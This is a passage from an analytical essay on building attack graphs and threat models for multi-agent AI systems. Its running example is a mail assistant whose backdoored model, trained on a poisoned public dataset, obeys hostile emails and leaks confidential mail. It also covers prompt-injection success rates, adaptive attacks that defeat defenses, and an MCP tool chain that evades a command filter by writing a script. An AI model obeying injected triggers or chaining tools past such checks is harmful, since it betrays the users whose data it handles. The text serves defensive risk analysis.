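| Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| The reader, with a 5% chance of a backdoor | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The attacker who emails the reader gains almost nothing by sending more emails, because a model without the backdoor ignores them all. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 fall in between. Some of the test scenarios were probably much easier to attack than others, so the later attempts were mostly on the hard ones. All three rows would have nearly the same entry in ATAG's database if it recorded only the rate for a single attempt.

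Attackers can also change their methods. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* assumes that an attacker doesn't improve during the attack, but researchers who tailor their attacks to a defense usually do far better than the original tests suggested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defenses, including StruQ and a relative of SecAlign. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defenses, although the rates originally reported were near zero for the majority.

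This makes the zero in the mail assistant's table doubtful. Let b be the chance of a backdoor, s the success rate against a backdoored model and q the rate against a clean one. The chance that all three agents obey is

P(theft) = b × s³ + (1 − b) × q³

With q = 0, this is 0.047, all of it due to the backdoor. With q = 0.9, it is about 0.74, and removing any chance of a backdoor would lower it only to 0.73. For an attacker that strong, leaving the edge from the dataset to the email out of the graph would barely change the result.

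But 90% isn't the right number for every attacker either. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in some settings full knowledge of the model, to find out whether the defenses could be broken at all. Someone who emails the mail company can't see its fine-tuned model or watch how it responds to thousands of trial messages. *FRAME* (2025) similarly criticizes the standard tools for testing robustness for leaving out how a system is deployed and whether an attack is feasible for the people likely to try it.

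The value of q therefore depends on who is attacking. For a criminal who sends the same email to thousands of companies, q may be close to zero, so a backdoor would make a big difference. For a well-funded group that can build a good copy of the assistant, q could be high enough that poisoning the dataset isn't worth the trouble.

### How often anyone tries

A success rate is the chance that an attack works if someone attempts it. The 5% has to cover more than that, because a backdoor can exist only if somebody planted one:

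P(backdoor) = P(someone poisons the dataset) × P(the poison takes hold) × P(the backdoor survives later training)

Experiments provide evidence about the last two factors, and for some attacks both are close to 1. Almost no evidence exists about the first factor. If attackers had poisoned one such dataset in a thousand, the chance of a backdoor couldn't be above 0.001, and the chance of the theft (with q = 0) would be below 0.001 instead of 0.047.

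Surveys offer little help in estimating these probabilities. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a study of 139 practitioners, begins by noting that little is known about how often attacks on machine learning occur in practice. It found no organizational factor that predicted exposure to threats, so the mail company couldn't improve its estimate by looking up companies of its size or industry.

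Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real-world applications may not immediately need models that resist adversarial attacks. The defenses take substantial resources and make models less accurate, and other design choices may remove the risk with fewer resources. If this argument is right, multiplying success rates without considering whether anyone would attack exaggerates the danger, even if the rates were measured carefully.

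A low rate of attack may not last, though. If companies adopt defenses that stop ordinary injections, planting a backdoor becomes more attractive, so the first factor could rise as q falls. Past incidents would be a poor basis for predicting that rise.

Most Bayesian attack graphs assume that an attack is under way, which avoids having to estimate how likely one is. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* gives the attacker's starting node a probability of 1 and criticizes earlier work that let an administrator choose a lower value. In its example, the starting node has a probability of 0.7. Evidence that the attacker has reached one part of the network then raises the probabilities everywhere, including at a node the evidence has no bearing on, which the paper calls misleading.

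That criticism is fair if the 0.7 represents the attacker's skill. If it represents the chance that there is an attacker, the increase is correct, because a break-in is good evidence that an attacker exists. The simplest solution for the mail company is to calculate the chance of theft given a poisoned dataset and a hostile email, and to state separately that nobody knows how common poisoned datasets are.

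### Making decisions without good numbers

One response is to leave the numbers out, since a plain logical graph is enough to single out the sender's permission to write to outsiders. Nagaraja and Bahsi prefer scores to purely qualitative ratings, which are hard to compare between systems because they have no common standard and rarely refer to known flaws. But when an analyst has to invent the CVSS ratings for a step, the resulting score is based on no more evidence than a rating of "high". A better objection to leaving the numbers out is that the graph would not show poisoning that only makes an attack more likely to succeed.

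Another way to get probabilities is to ask experts, as Bitton and colleagues did for their scoring system. They used the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare two items at a time. For example, experts judged whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain data similar to the training set or the ability to manipulate what a sensor records, and rated the difference on a nine-level scale. To limit the number of questions, the experts compared only items in the same part of a hierarchy. Comparing every pair among twenty items would take 190 comparisons, but splitting them into four groups of five takes only 40, plus 6 to compare the groups.

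Experts whose answers contradicted each other had to revise them. Agreement among the eight was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Bitton and colleagues count anything above 0.6 as strong. Strong agreement doesn't show that the experts' view was accurate. They also judged attacks in general rather than attacks on one system. Poisoning ranked relatively low in severity because the attacker must be able to write to the training data, but anyone could do that in the mail company's case.

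Experts could instead estimate the chance of a backdoor directly, preferably as a range. If the mail company's experts put b between 0.001 and 0.2 and s between 0.5 and 0.98, the chance of the theft (again with q = 0) would be between 0.0001 and 0.19. That range reflects the experts' uncertainty, but it is too wide for the company to work out how much to spend.

Finding out which inputs matter can still be useful. Changing s from 0.9 to 1 moves the result from 0.036 to 0.05, whereas changing b from 1% to 10% moves it from 0.009 to 0.09. The mail company would therefore gain little from another experiment on how reliably triggers work. It would learn more by finding out who can edit the public dataset and whether anyone has tampered with it.

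Some choices don't depend on the uncertain numbers. Suppose the company can afford either to screen its training data, which might halve the chance of a backdoor, or to have staff approve messages to new addresses. Halving b can't reduce P(theft) by more than half, whatever the values of b, s and q. So if staff would catch more than half of the attempted thefts, approval is the better choice.

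## Can the graphs be built and computed for large systems?

Computers can generate attack graphs for networks of thousands of machines, and most AI applications have far fewer agents. Even small systems can be hard to analyze, though, because the number of paths through a graph can grow exponentially and exact probabilities can take too long to calculate. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. For AI systems, maintaining the rules and facts is probably the biggest difficulty, because tools, agents and models change so often.

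### Generating the graph

A state-based graph can grow exponentially because each node is a snapshot of the whole system. Suppose an attacker can take ten steps in any order. The graph needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 snapshots to cover every combination of completed steps, and it has more than 3.6 million paths, one for each ordering. A logical graph needs only one node for each step and one for each result, because under monotonicity the order doesn't matter.

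Sheyner and colleagues' first example in 2002 had 2⁹¹ possible snapshots, but the attacker could reach only 101 of them, and the tool finished in about five seconds. They then added two machines, four kinds of attack, and some extra flaws and firewall settings. The attacker could now reach 6,190 snapshots, and the graph took two hours to generate. Model checking took only five minutes of that, so better code would have helped, but only until systems grew larger, because each new fact can still double the number of snapshots.

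Ou and colleagues proved that a logical attack graph grows much more slowly. The rule that MulVAL can apply in the most ways lets an attacker move from a machine they control to another machine. That rule has two machine variables, so on a network of N machines it can apply in roughly N² ways at most. The size of the graph is therefore O(N²), so doubling the number of machines makes the graph about four times as large in the worst case. Building the graph from the recorded derivation steps takes O(N² log N) time, because the program also has to look up each node in a table.

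In tests on simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines, all able to contact each other, the running time grew faster than the square of the number of machines but slower than the cube. The largest test nearly filled the 1 GB of memory in an ordinary 2006 desktop computer. A year earlier, a review had found that no system had analyzed a network of more than 20 machines. Other researchers have tested a graph generator on real networks of up to 3,400 machines and simulated ones of more than 40,000.

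Polynomial growth can still require a lot of computation. *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (Li, 2025) used a university's high-performance computing cluster, and it describes the newer kinds of graph as "not completely free of the scalability issue".

The N² bound also depends on the rules. ATAG's rule for leaked instructions has three agent variables, one for the agent that leaks and two for agents that feed it. With n agents, all connected to each other, the rule could apply in up to n³ ways, which is 125 for the five-agent email responder and a billion for 1,000 agents. An analyst can avoid this by splitting the rule into three, each with at most two agent variables. One rule would derive that an agent has a compromised source of the first kind, another would do the same for the second kind, and the main rule would combine the two results.

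### Listing the paths

A small graph can contain a huge number of paths. Suppose an application arranges its agents in layers of five, and each agent passes its output to every agent in the next layer. An attack can enter at any agent in the first layer and end at any agent in the last.

| Layers | Agents | Links | End-to-end paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 75 | 625 |
| 6 | 30 | 125 | 15,625 |
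| 10 | 50 | 225 | 9,765,625 |

Each extra layer adds 25 links but multiplies the number of paths by five. The number of paths also grows exponentially on ordinary networks, as Ou and colleagues found when they used the first version of MulVAL to list the paths on a real network of 20 machines.

ATAG generates a compact logical graph and then lists every path in it. The algorithm starts a path at each attack step that requires only facts. It then replaces each path with longer ones, one for each step that could come next, until no path can be extended. Gandhi and colleagues tested ATAG on applications with three and five agents, where listing every path is easy, and left larger applications to later work.

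The list can also be misleading. In the email responder, ATAG's rules give four chains of steps from the first injection to the data leak. One is direct, one goes through the leaked instructions, and two go through the agent that fetches mail. The algorithm would list these as four attack paths, but the rules require the attacker to complete all four, so they are parts of a single attack. The algorithm also gives each path the score of its final goal, so all paths to the same goal tie. Because it doesn't check for repeated nodes, it would never finish on a graph with a cycle, such as the loop from the mail assistant's sender back to its reader.

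Most questions don't require a list. To find the most likely route through the layered application, a program can work through the layers in order and record only the best route to each agent so far:

best(v) = the largest value of best(u) × p(u → v), over all agents u that feed v

Here p(u → v) is the chance that an attack gets from u to v. For six layers, this takes 125 multiplications, one per link, instead of a separate calculation for each of 15,625 paths.

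Checking whether a proposed set of defenses works is also easy. A program deletes the attacks that the defenses stop and looks for any remaining route to the goal, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest set of attacks to block is much harder. *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Trying every subset of 12 attacks takes 4,096 checks, and trying every subset of 40 would take about a trillion.

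Jha and colleagues therefore offer a greedy algorithm, which picks attacks to block one at a time, with a guaranteed limit on how much larger the resulting set can be than the smallest one. A program can also quickly find a set with nothing unnecessary in it, but a smaller set may exist. In the file-server graph, such a set might consist of fixes for both the flawed program and the loose settings, when protecting the web server alone would be enough.

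### Calculating probabilities

Calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian attack graph is NP-hard in general. According to *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, exact methods are limited to graphs of roughly 100 to 1,000 nodes, and they do worst on dense graphs. Company networks often have thousands of machines with several flaws each.

Exact probabilities are hard to calculate because nodes can share causes, as the mail assistant's agents do, so a program has to track combinations of compromised nodes. The number of paths is a poor guide to how hard this is. The six-layer application's graph has 15,625 paths, but the chances for each layer depend only on which of the five agents in the previous layer are compromised, so the program needs to track only 2⁵ = 32 combinations at a time. With 30 agents in each layer, it would have to track 2³⁰ combinations, or more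 than a billion.

Loopy belief propagation is an approximate method that avoids tracking all these combinations. Each node repeatedly updates its estimate using messages from its neighbors until the estimates settle. On a graph with loops, the method can count the same evidence more than once, so the answer may be slightly wrong. In tests on artificial attack graphs with thousands of nodes, the running time grew in proportion to the number of nodes, and the typical error was below 0.03. These results are not guaranteed for every graph, because even approximate inference is NP-hard in general.

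*Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* defends the approximation by arguing that analysts mainly use the probabilities to rank threats, and that the inputs are rough estimates anyway. That is reasonable when the threats' probabilities are far apart, but an error of 0.03 could turn the earlier estimate of 0.047 for the theft from the mail assistant into about 0.02 or 0.08.

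The mail company can calculate P(theft) exactly because its three agents share only one uncertain cause, so the formula had to cover only two cases. A company with ten models, any of which might have a backdoor, would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 calculations, which is still practical if each one is quick.

### Writing and updating the rules

People do most of the rule-writing by hand, often without knowing what others have written. Tayouri and colleagues searched 938 publications that mention MulVAL to find the 38 that added rules. They published the rules as a single list, so other analysts don't have to repeat the search. But anyone who combines rules from different papers still has to check that the terms match, since "execCode" has different meanings in MulVAL and ATAG.

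A company that patches a flaw can easily update its Bayesian graph by setting the chance of exploiting that flaw to zero and keeping the rest. A new flaw or machine requires a new graph, but generating one takes little work if the existing rules cover the addition.

Changing the model can take much more work, because facts about weaknesses, like the records in ATAG's database, apply to only one model version. Suppose the mail company tests its model with 20 kinds of attack, 50 times each. It would have to repeat those 1,000 tests after every round of training.

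Language models can help write the rules. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o wrote rules and MulVAL then derived the graphs. This division of labor is sensible because an expert can review each rule before anyone uses it, and MulVAL adds only what follows from the rules and facts. But a plausible but wrong rule would add the same false edge to every graph that uses it.

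### Finding links between tools

On an ordinary network, firewalls limit which machines can contact each other. Agents that share a memory have no such limits, because text that one agent writes there could carry instructions to any of the others. With 100 agents, there are 9,900 possible one-way links. An analyst can reduce these to 200 by giving the memory its own node, with one link to it and one link from it for each agent. Tayouri and colleagues describe a similar approach for networks, in which a "prerequisite" node can replace many separate links by standing for a whole group of reachable machines.

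The analyst also has to find the links, which may not appear anywhere in the code. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Each server offers a set of tools, and a model or user decides which ones to use and in what order while the application is running.

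In one of their examples, a server has a tool that writes files and a tool that runs commands. The second tool refuses dangerous commands, such as deleting files. An attacker can use the first tool to write a script containing a forbidden command and then ask the second tool to run the script. The attack works because the second tool checks the text of the request but not the contents of the script. Neither tool calls the other, so an ordinary analysis of the code would find no connection between them. Writing the file is an enabling step, since it does no harm until the script runs.

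Zha and colleagues' SCAN-MCP uses a language model to judge, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first tool could pass something to the second or create a condition that the second needs. Ordinary code then searches the resulting graph for chains that start with untrusted input and end in a dangerous operation. A language model drafts an attack for each chain.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of possible vulnerabilities across 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, and 8,422 of the reports involved a chain of tools. The team tested all 20 chain reports from a sample of 100 servers and reproduced 19 of the attacks. They also tried to cause the same harm with only the last tool in each chain, and failed all 19 times. Chains like these are good evidence for using a graph, because a review of each tool alone could easily miss them.

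The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. Zha and colleagues measured about 0.44 seconds and $0.00041 per pair on a server with 22 tools. The table applies those rates to larger sets of tools.

| Tools in one graph | Ordered pairs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 462 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 73 minutes | $4 |
| 90,200 | 8.1 billion | 113 years | $3.3 million |

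A company needs a graph of only its own tools, not of every public tool. A company with 100 tools could check every pair, including pairs on different servers, and a new tool would add only 200 pairs. However, SCAN-MCP doesn't search for chains across servers, because tools on different servers can share data through files, web requests, prompts and credentials in ways that are hard to trace and reproduce.

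Besides checking the pairs, the program has to search for chains. A server with 50 tools has more than 5.6 million possible sequences of two to four tools. SCAN-MCP keeps the search manageable by discarding unlikely links and ignoring chains of more than four tools, so it would miss longer attacks.

Its filters also discard some real attacks. Without them, Zha and colleagues confirmed 27 chains in the sample instead of 19, but had to check 96 reports instead of 20. None of the 20 chain reports they tested in the main study came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers produced 31% of all chain reports. The confirmation rate of 19 out of 20 may therefore be too high for large servers, where an automatic tool would be most useful.

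Like AgentLens, SCAN-MCP works from code and would miss a backdoor in the model's weights.

### Can language models draw the whole graph?

Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GARAGE*, gave language models the harder task of producing a complete attack graph for a car. They chose four published attacks, on a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3. Eight models attempted each attack ten times, for 320 runs. The models received a description of the car's electronics and material from a database of known flaws and attacks. The researchers removed the attack being tested from the database and didn't tell the models which car it was.

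Their main score measures whether an attacker could follow the proposed path. Each valid step earns credit until the first broken one, and later steps earn nothing. The three proprietary models averaged 59.0 out of 100, and the five open-weight models averaged 39.2. The components described in the paper add up to only 90, so the scores may be slightly better than they look. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the scoring and was also one of the models tested, but two other models that judged half of the runs ranked the results similarly.

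The models at least partly identified the attacker's method of entry 95% of the time and the final effect on the car 99% of the time. They did so only 15% of the time for the step where the attacker gets malicious code to run. That step usually depends on details of one product, such as a flaw in a particular Bluetooth library in the Nissan, and a model can't work out such details from attacks on other cars.

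Overall, 55.6% of the graphs were logically complete, and 76.9% contained at least one invented element, such as a nonexistent CVE number. Invented flaws are a serious problem because a defender might spend time on an attack path that doesn't exist while a real one stays open.

The database made almost no difference. The average score was 46.6 with it and 47.8 without it. The models seem to have relied mostly on what they learned in training, which may well have included these attacks, since all four are public and well documented. A model could still recall an attack that was removed from the database, so the scores could overstate how well these models would do on a system that nobody has attacked before. However, all eight models are behind the current frontier, and newer ones would probably do better.

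The results transfer only partly to AI applications. Pi and colleagues studied cars from 2014 to 2018, and a car's parts and connections stay the same while it is running. An agent may pick up a new tool or document mid-task, so even a correct graph could soon be out of date.

The pattern of failures is more likely to carry over. A language model could probably draft the general route from a poisoned dataset to stolen mail, since published research covers both ends of it. The hard part is again finding out a detail of one product, in this case whether a backdoor survived the company's own training, and no model can learn that by reading about other systems. Even with the most expensive model, the drafts in Pi and colleagues' study cost less than ten cents each, so most of the expense would be in having an expert check the draft and in testing the facts it depends on.

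## Do technique lists hide the steps that enable others?

Technique lists can hide the steps that enable others, although the main lists have an entry for every important step in the theft from the mail assistant. Those entries don't show that the poisoned dataset becomes important once the company has blocked ordinary prompt injections. A graph can show this if someone has written a rule for tampered models. Without that rule, the graph leaves out the dataset, which a list at least names.

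### The mail assistant's minimal cut sets

The five rules for the mail assistant used twelve facts. Grouping those facts, and leaving out the fixed connections among the agents, gives six conditions for the theft through the backdoor:

| Letter | Condition |
|---|---|
| H | A hostile email reaches the reader |
| F | The email contains the trigger phrase |
| D | The company trained its model on the poisoned dataset |
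| V | The backdoor survived the later training |
| R | The planner can search confidential mail |
| S | The sender can write to outside addresses |

The attacker might also succeed without a backdoor. Let O mean that the model obeys ordinary injected instructions. Then

theft = H ∧ R ∧ S ∧ (O ∨ (F ∧ D ∧ V))

If the company has no defense against prompt injection, O is true and the formula reduces to H ∧ R ∧ S. The only minimal cut set is {H, R, S}, which doesn't include the dataset. That fits Chen and colleagues' phishing test, where the trigger added nothing to the strongest ordinary injection on an undefended model.

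If the company then trains the model to resist injection, and the defense stops every ordinary attempt, O is false and the attacker needs all six conditions. Many defenses stop some ordinary injections but not others.

| Defense against ordinary injection | Minimal cut sets | Conditions in every set |
|---|---|---|
| None | {H, R, S} | H, R, S |
| Stops some attempts | {H, O, R, S} and {H, F, D, V, R, S} | H, R, S |
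| Stops all attempts | {H, F, D, V, R, S} | All six |

The company's own repair therefore makes the dataset essential to the attacker, who didn't need it before. A fixed ranking can't show this change. OWASP's 2026 list ranks poisoning fifth whether a company has no defense or an excellent one. A team that treats the entries as separate tasks might test its defense, mark prompt injection as finished and never look at poisoning again, even though poisoning is now the attacker's only way in.

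A condition that appears in every set still isn't necessarily the best one to remove. With a perfect injection defense, removing any of the six would stop the theft, and some are much easier to remove than others:

- The company can't refuse email from strangers (H), and it can't filter out a phrase it doesn't know (F).
- It could replace the dataset (D), but it would need a cleaner one and would have to train and test the model again.
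- It could try to repair the model (V), although the repair that Chen and colleagues tested worked for some attacks and not others.
- It could limit the planner to past correspondence with whoever is writing (R). An attacker posing as a new customer would then find nothing confidential.
- It could have staff approve messages to new addresses (S), which takes time every day but requires no work on the model.

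The last two are probably the cheapest, and they work in every row of the table if staff catch the bad messages. Removing the poisoned dataset stops the theft only in the bottom row.

The dataset's place in every set also depends on what the analyst thought to include. Suppose someone could have tampered with the open-weight model before the company downloaded it, and call that condition W. With a perfect defense, the formula becomes

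theft = H ∧ F ∧ V ∧ R ∧ S ∧ (D ∨ W)

There are now two minimal cut sets, one with D and one with W. Cleaning the dataset would leave the route through W open, but restricting the sender would close both.

The OWASP list works fairly well here. Excessive Agency is third, which would lead a team to check the permissions, and supply chain is fourth, which would lead it to ask about W. A team working down the list would reach the easy repair before poisoning. It would not learn why that repair covers both routes, but it might not need to.

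### Scores for one technique at a time

A stronger complaint is that if a team scores the severity of each technique separately and addresses the highest-scoring ones first, it may put off defending against a step that mainly enables another.

The expert survey behind Bitton and colleagues' scoring system is the best evidence that technique lists can hide the steps that enable others. The researchers averaged the eight experts' answers into weights and calculated each attack's severity as a weighted average of its attributes, such as the access an attacker needs, the type of harm and how well the attack works.

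The attacker's requirements affected the scores more than impact or success rate did. Attacks that require little more than sending queries to a model, either to find inputs that fool it or to copy it, therefore scored highest. Poisoning scored low because it requires write access to the training data.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a calculation can go wrong for the mail company. Each attribute has a score from 0 to 1, and the company already has a perfect defense against ordinary injection.

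| | Weight | Hostile email | Poisoning a private dataset | Poisoning a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of access | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Impact | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Success rate | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Severity | | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The hostile email ranks above poisoning a private dataset, even though the email never works, because averaging lets a high access score make up for a success rate of zero. An AND node in an attack graph would multiply the two values and give zero.

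The poisoning score also depends heavily on who can write to the dataset. If the team copied a general severity score that assumes private data, it would use 0.55 instead of the 0.90 that fits its own situation.

Correcting the access score still leaves out how one step enables another. If the company's model has a backdoor, an email with the trigger might succeed 98% of the time, which would raise the email's severity from 0.60 to about 0.80. That increase comes from the poisoning, but it appears in the column for the email. Someone who scored the poisoning and the email separately would have no reason to connect them.

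The survey is limited evidence, however. It included no question about whether poisoning makes prompt injection easier. It shows that a reasonable scoring method can rate an enabling step low, but not how often security teams neglect poisoning because of such scores.

### What a graph can leave out

Bitton and colleagues also ranked poisoning low in their attack graph, with a risk of 0.1 against 0.2 for the direct path. The figure was lower because the attacker in that particular network had to break into two machines to reach the training data, so the low ranking was not the same mistake.

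If the training data had come from a public website, as the mail company's did, neither break-in would be necessary. The same formulas would then give

0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.23

That is slightly above the direct path's 0.2, so poisoning would move into first place. The 0.35 is the questionable rating for the attack on the model. Unlike a general severity score, a graph can adjust the ranking to the system, as long as the graph includes a path for poisoning.

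MulVAL's graphs had no such path until Bitton and colleagues added their rules. On the same test network, the earlier rules could have shown an attacker taking over the web server and perhaps altering records in the database. They could not have shown the effect on the model, so an analyst might have rated the database fairly unimportant.

ATAG's rules would cause a similar problem for the mail assistant because they include no facts about tampering before deployment. Suppose the company tests its defended model, finds that every ordinary injection fails, and removes the matching weakness from the graph. MulVAL could then no longer derive any theft, and the number of minimal cut sets would fall to zero when it should be one.

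A rule missing from an attack graph is hard to notice, because nothing in the graph marks the missing path and "no path found" looks like the result of a thorough analysis. With a list, a team can see that it hasn't investigated the entry for poisoning. The mail company would be safer with the OWASP list than with ATAG's graph alone, although a graph with the five rules would be better than either for this attack.

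### Links based on shared mentions and labels

Researchers have tried to connect catalogue entries so that each company doesn't have to do it itself. An analyst can use a connection in different ways depending on whether it means that two things appear together or that one helps cause the other.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, used AI agents to build a large threat graph. A literature search returned 4,820 articles, and the agents extracted attack methods from a random sample of 300. One diagram of the results connects nine stages of a model's life to 55 attack methods, and those methods to 21 vulnerabilities. A thick line means two items often occur together across the sources.

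Such a line is weak evidence that one thing enables another. An article that surveys 20 attacks mentions 190 pairs of them, and most of those pairs may be unrelated. For example, a line between data poisoning (a vulnerability in the diagram) and automated jailbreaking (an attack method) could simply mean that researchers who write about one tend to write about the other.

The team also built a much larger graph, with 57,812 nodes, to predict how severe software flaws are. Some of its edges are facts from public records, such as which product has which flaw. The program adds others by comparing text, connecting a flaw to an attack technique if their descriptions share enough vocabulary. The paper defines these edges as "Same exploit mechanism", but two descriptions can easily share vocabulary when the mechanisms are different.

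Another passage labels some edges "causes". One chain of these edges runs from data poisoning to corrupted training to failures when the model is in use, and has a value of 0.78. This value measures how much the chain influenced the program's severity prediction, though an analyst could mistake it for the probability that poisoning leads to a failure. Foundjem and colleagues acknowledge that the program's reasoning is learned and that it doesn't reason counterfactually. This means it doesn't work out what would happen if a step were missing, which is necessary for finding a minimal cut set.

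The connections contain useful information. When the researchers removed any one type and retrained the program, the correlation between its predictions and CVSS scores fell by at least 0.09. But CVSS rates each flaw separately, and the program learned partly from those ratings, so if CVSS underrates an enabling flaw, the program will probably underrate it too.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and gave each threat four kinds of label:

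- the part of the system affected, such as memory or reasoning
- the boundary that the attack crosses, such as the one between an agent and its tools
- the security property violated, such as confidentiality
- the type of agent system in which researchers have tested it

For the hostile email, the labels might be reasoning, outside content, confidentiality and multi-agent. Together they describe the threat more fully than a single category would, but they all describe that one threat, and nothing connects it to an earlier one. According to the introduction, the scheme is a way to follow a compromise through a system. But according to the description of the method, it links the labels "without encoding temporal order or causal sequences", so the links show only association.

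The review also leaves out general studies of poisoned training data unless the attack involves something specific to agents. Under that rule, it would probably include Boisvert and colleagues' backdoored agents but exclude Shao and colleagues' experiments on ordinary language tasks. An analyst who relied on the review could miss the best evidence that poisoning makes a model more vulnerable to prompt injection in general.

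Baek and colleagues are more helpful on which threats researchers have tested. They examined 22 studies with public code, data or attack prompts. Most of the attacks went through prompts, memory or tools, and most targeted a single agent. Researchers gave less attention to attacks that persist for a long time or spread through complex groups of agents. The theft from the mail assistant has both features, so an analyst will probably find few measurements for its later steps.

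### Counting catalogue entries

Even without any links, comparing catalogues can point to an enabling step. *The True Nature of Most Threats Behind AI-ML*, a 2026 slide presentation by Garcia, sorts the threats in six catalogues by primary attack vector. Garcia is a security architect at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the presentation gives personal opinions.

| Type of threat | Catalogues | Entries | Entries that center on data |
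|---|---|---|---|
| General | OWASP AI Exchange, OWASP ML Top 10, PLOT4AI | 42 | 27 (64%) |
| Generative | OWASP's LLM list with its data security guidance | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| Agentic | OWASP's agentic threats, CSA Maestro | 70 | 20 (29%) |

Garcia concludes that most threats to AI are familiar data-security problems and that companies should pay for data controls before model controls. Garcia recommends starting by mapping every training dataset and other data source. The mail company would have to examine its public dataset to do this, so it could find the enabling step without knowing what that step enables.

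The counts are weaker support for that advice. The slides describe the 42 general threats as distinct, but 42 is also the total number of entries in the three catalogues (12 + 10 + 20). If each catalogue has an entry for poisoning, poisoning counts three times. The definition of data is also very broad. It includes model weights, prompts, retrieved documents and anything the model receives while running, so the poisoned dataset and the hostile email are both data.

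The method also allows only one primary vector per threat, which hides the combination that makes a backdoor work. The presentation has no links between entries to show which ones occur together or which cause others.

### Links that state what an attack requires

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) comes much closer to what an attack graph offers. It starts from a system's assets, the things an attacker might want to read, change or block, and describes eight types, including inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters.

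They also replace a simple "can read" or "can write" with nine levels of control. For changing an asset, the levels are:

- make arbitrary changes: alter any part of it
- make limited changes: alter some of it, or alter it only in ways that nobody will notice
- influence: affect it indirectly, through something else
- contribute: add to it without being able to read the rest

The "Contribute" level matters most for the mail assistant. Strangers have it when they add examples to a public dataset or when their email becomes part of a model's prompt.

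The catalogue by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues lists the minimum control that each attack requires. A backdoor attack needs the ability to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to the model's inputs. They stress that neither is enough alone, so the entry is in effect an AND node. This agrees with the cut sets for the mail assistant. Several flaws may give an attacker the same control over an asset, which makes that control an OR node.

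A company using the method works out what control an attacker could gain over each of its assets. Software then picks out the attacks whose requirements are met. Many companies can use the same catalogue because it doesn't depend on any one product. A company can also check a newly added attack without repeating its own analysis. For parts from elsewhere, the company enters assumptions and justifies them. For example, it might trust a large, established supplier more than an anonymous account. The mail company would have to assume that anyone could contribute to its dataset.

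These links are causal in the sense that they show what an attack requires. They also connect one asset to another. Control over a training dataset gives an attacker influence over the model, and one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input. An analyst could use those two links to follow the attack from the dataset to the reader and then to the planner.

But a literal use of the catalogue would miss the attack on the mail assistant. The backdoor entry is based on an image classifier, where the attacker supplies the whole picture, so it requires the ability to make limited changes to the input. An attacker who sends a hostile email can only contribute part of the prompt, which is a weaker form of control under the paper's rules. The software would therefore classify the backdoor attack as impossible. An editor could fix this by adding a separate entry for language models, just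 as an analyst could fix ATAG by adding a rule, but each would first have to notice the problem.

The scheme also doesn't measure how much an attacker influences a model. It would count poisoning as influence whether the poisoning makes a model slightly easier to fool or plants a reliable backdoor. Like a plain logical graph, it therefore has trouble representing tampering that only improves the attacker's odds.

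Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues agree that a defender doesn't have to remove the original cause. If a model might have a backdoor, a company could compare the model's output with that of a second model or a different kind of sensor instead of retraining it. Restricting the mail assistant's sender follows the same reasoning. A catalogue that states each technique's requirements can help a defender choose such a fix because it shows which other conditions the attack needs.

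### How analysts perform

None of this evidence shows whether people make better decisions with a graph than with a list. Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with and without its paths, but they did not compare groups of analysts.

Foundjem and colleagues ran a two-week trial in which 16 analysts at an independent security center handled 412 incidents. Software sorted the alerts into high, medium and low priority using the severity scores from the large threat graph. The average time before an analyst first acted on an alert fell 24%, from 37 to 28 minutes, and the share of false alarms did not change significantly.

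That is a useful improvement, but the trial tested whether sorting alerts helps, not whether graphs help people think about attacks. Sorting by a good score from any other source might have saved as much time. Acting sooner also doesn't mean that someone has found the right cause.

A more direct test would be to give analysts a description of a system like the mail assistant and ask them to choose three repairs. One group would have the OWASP and ATLAS lists, and another would have an attack graph. A third could have a list that states what each attack requires, to show whether the diagram itself helps or whether the extra information is enough. The researchers could count how many in each group noticed that the injection defense made the dataset more important, and how many chose repairs that stopped the theft. Some graphs should have a rule missing, to test whether analysts notice the gap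 or trust the result.
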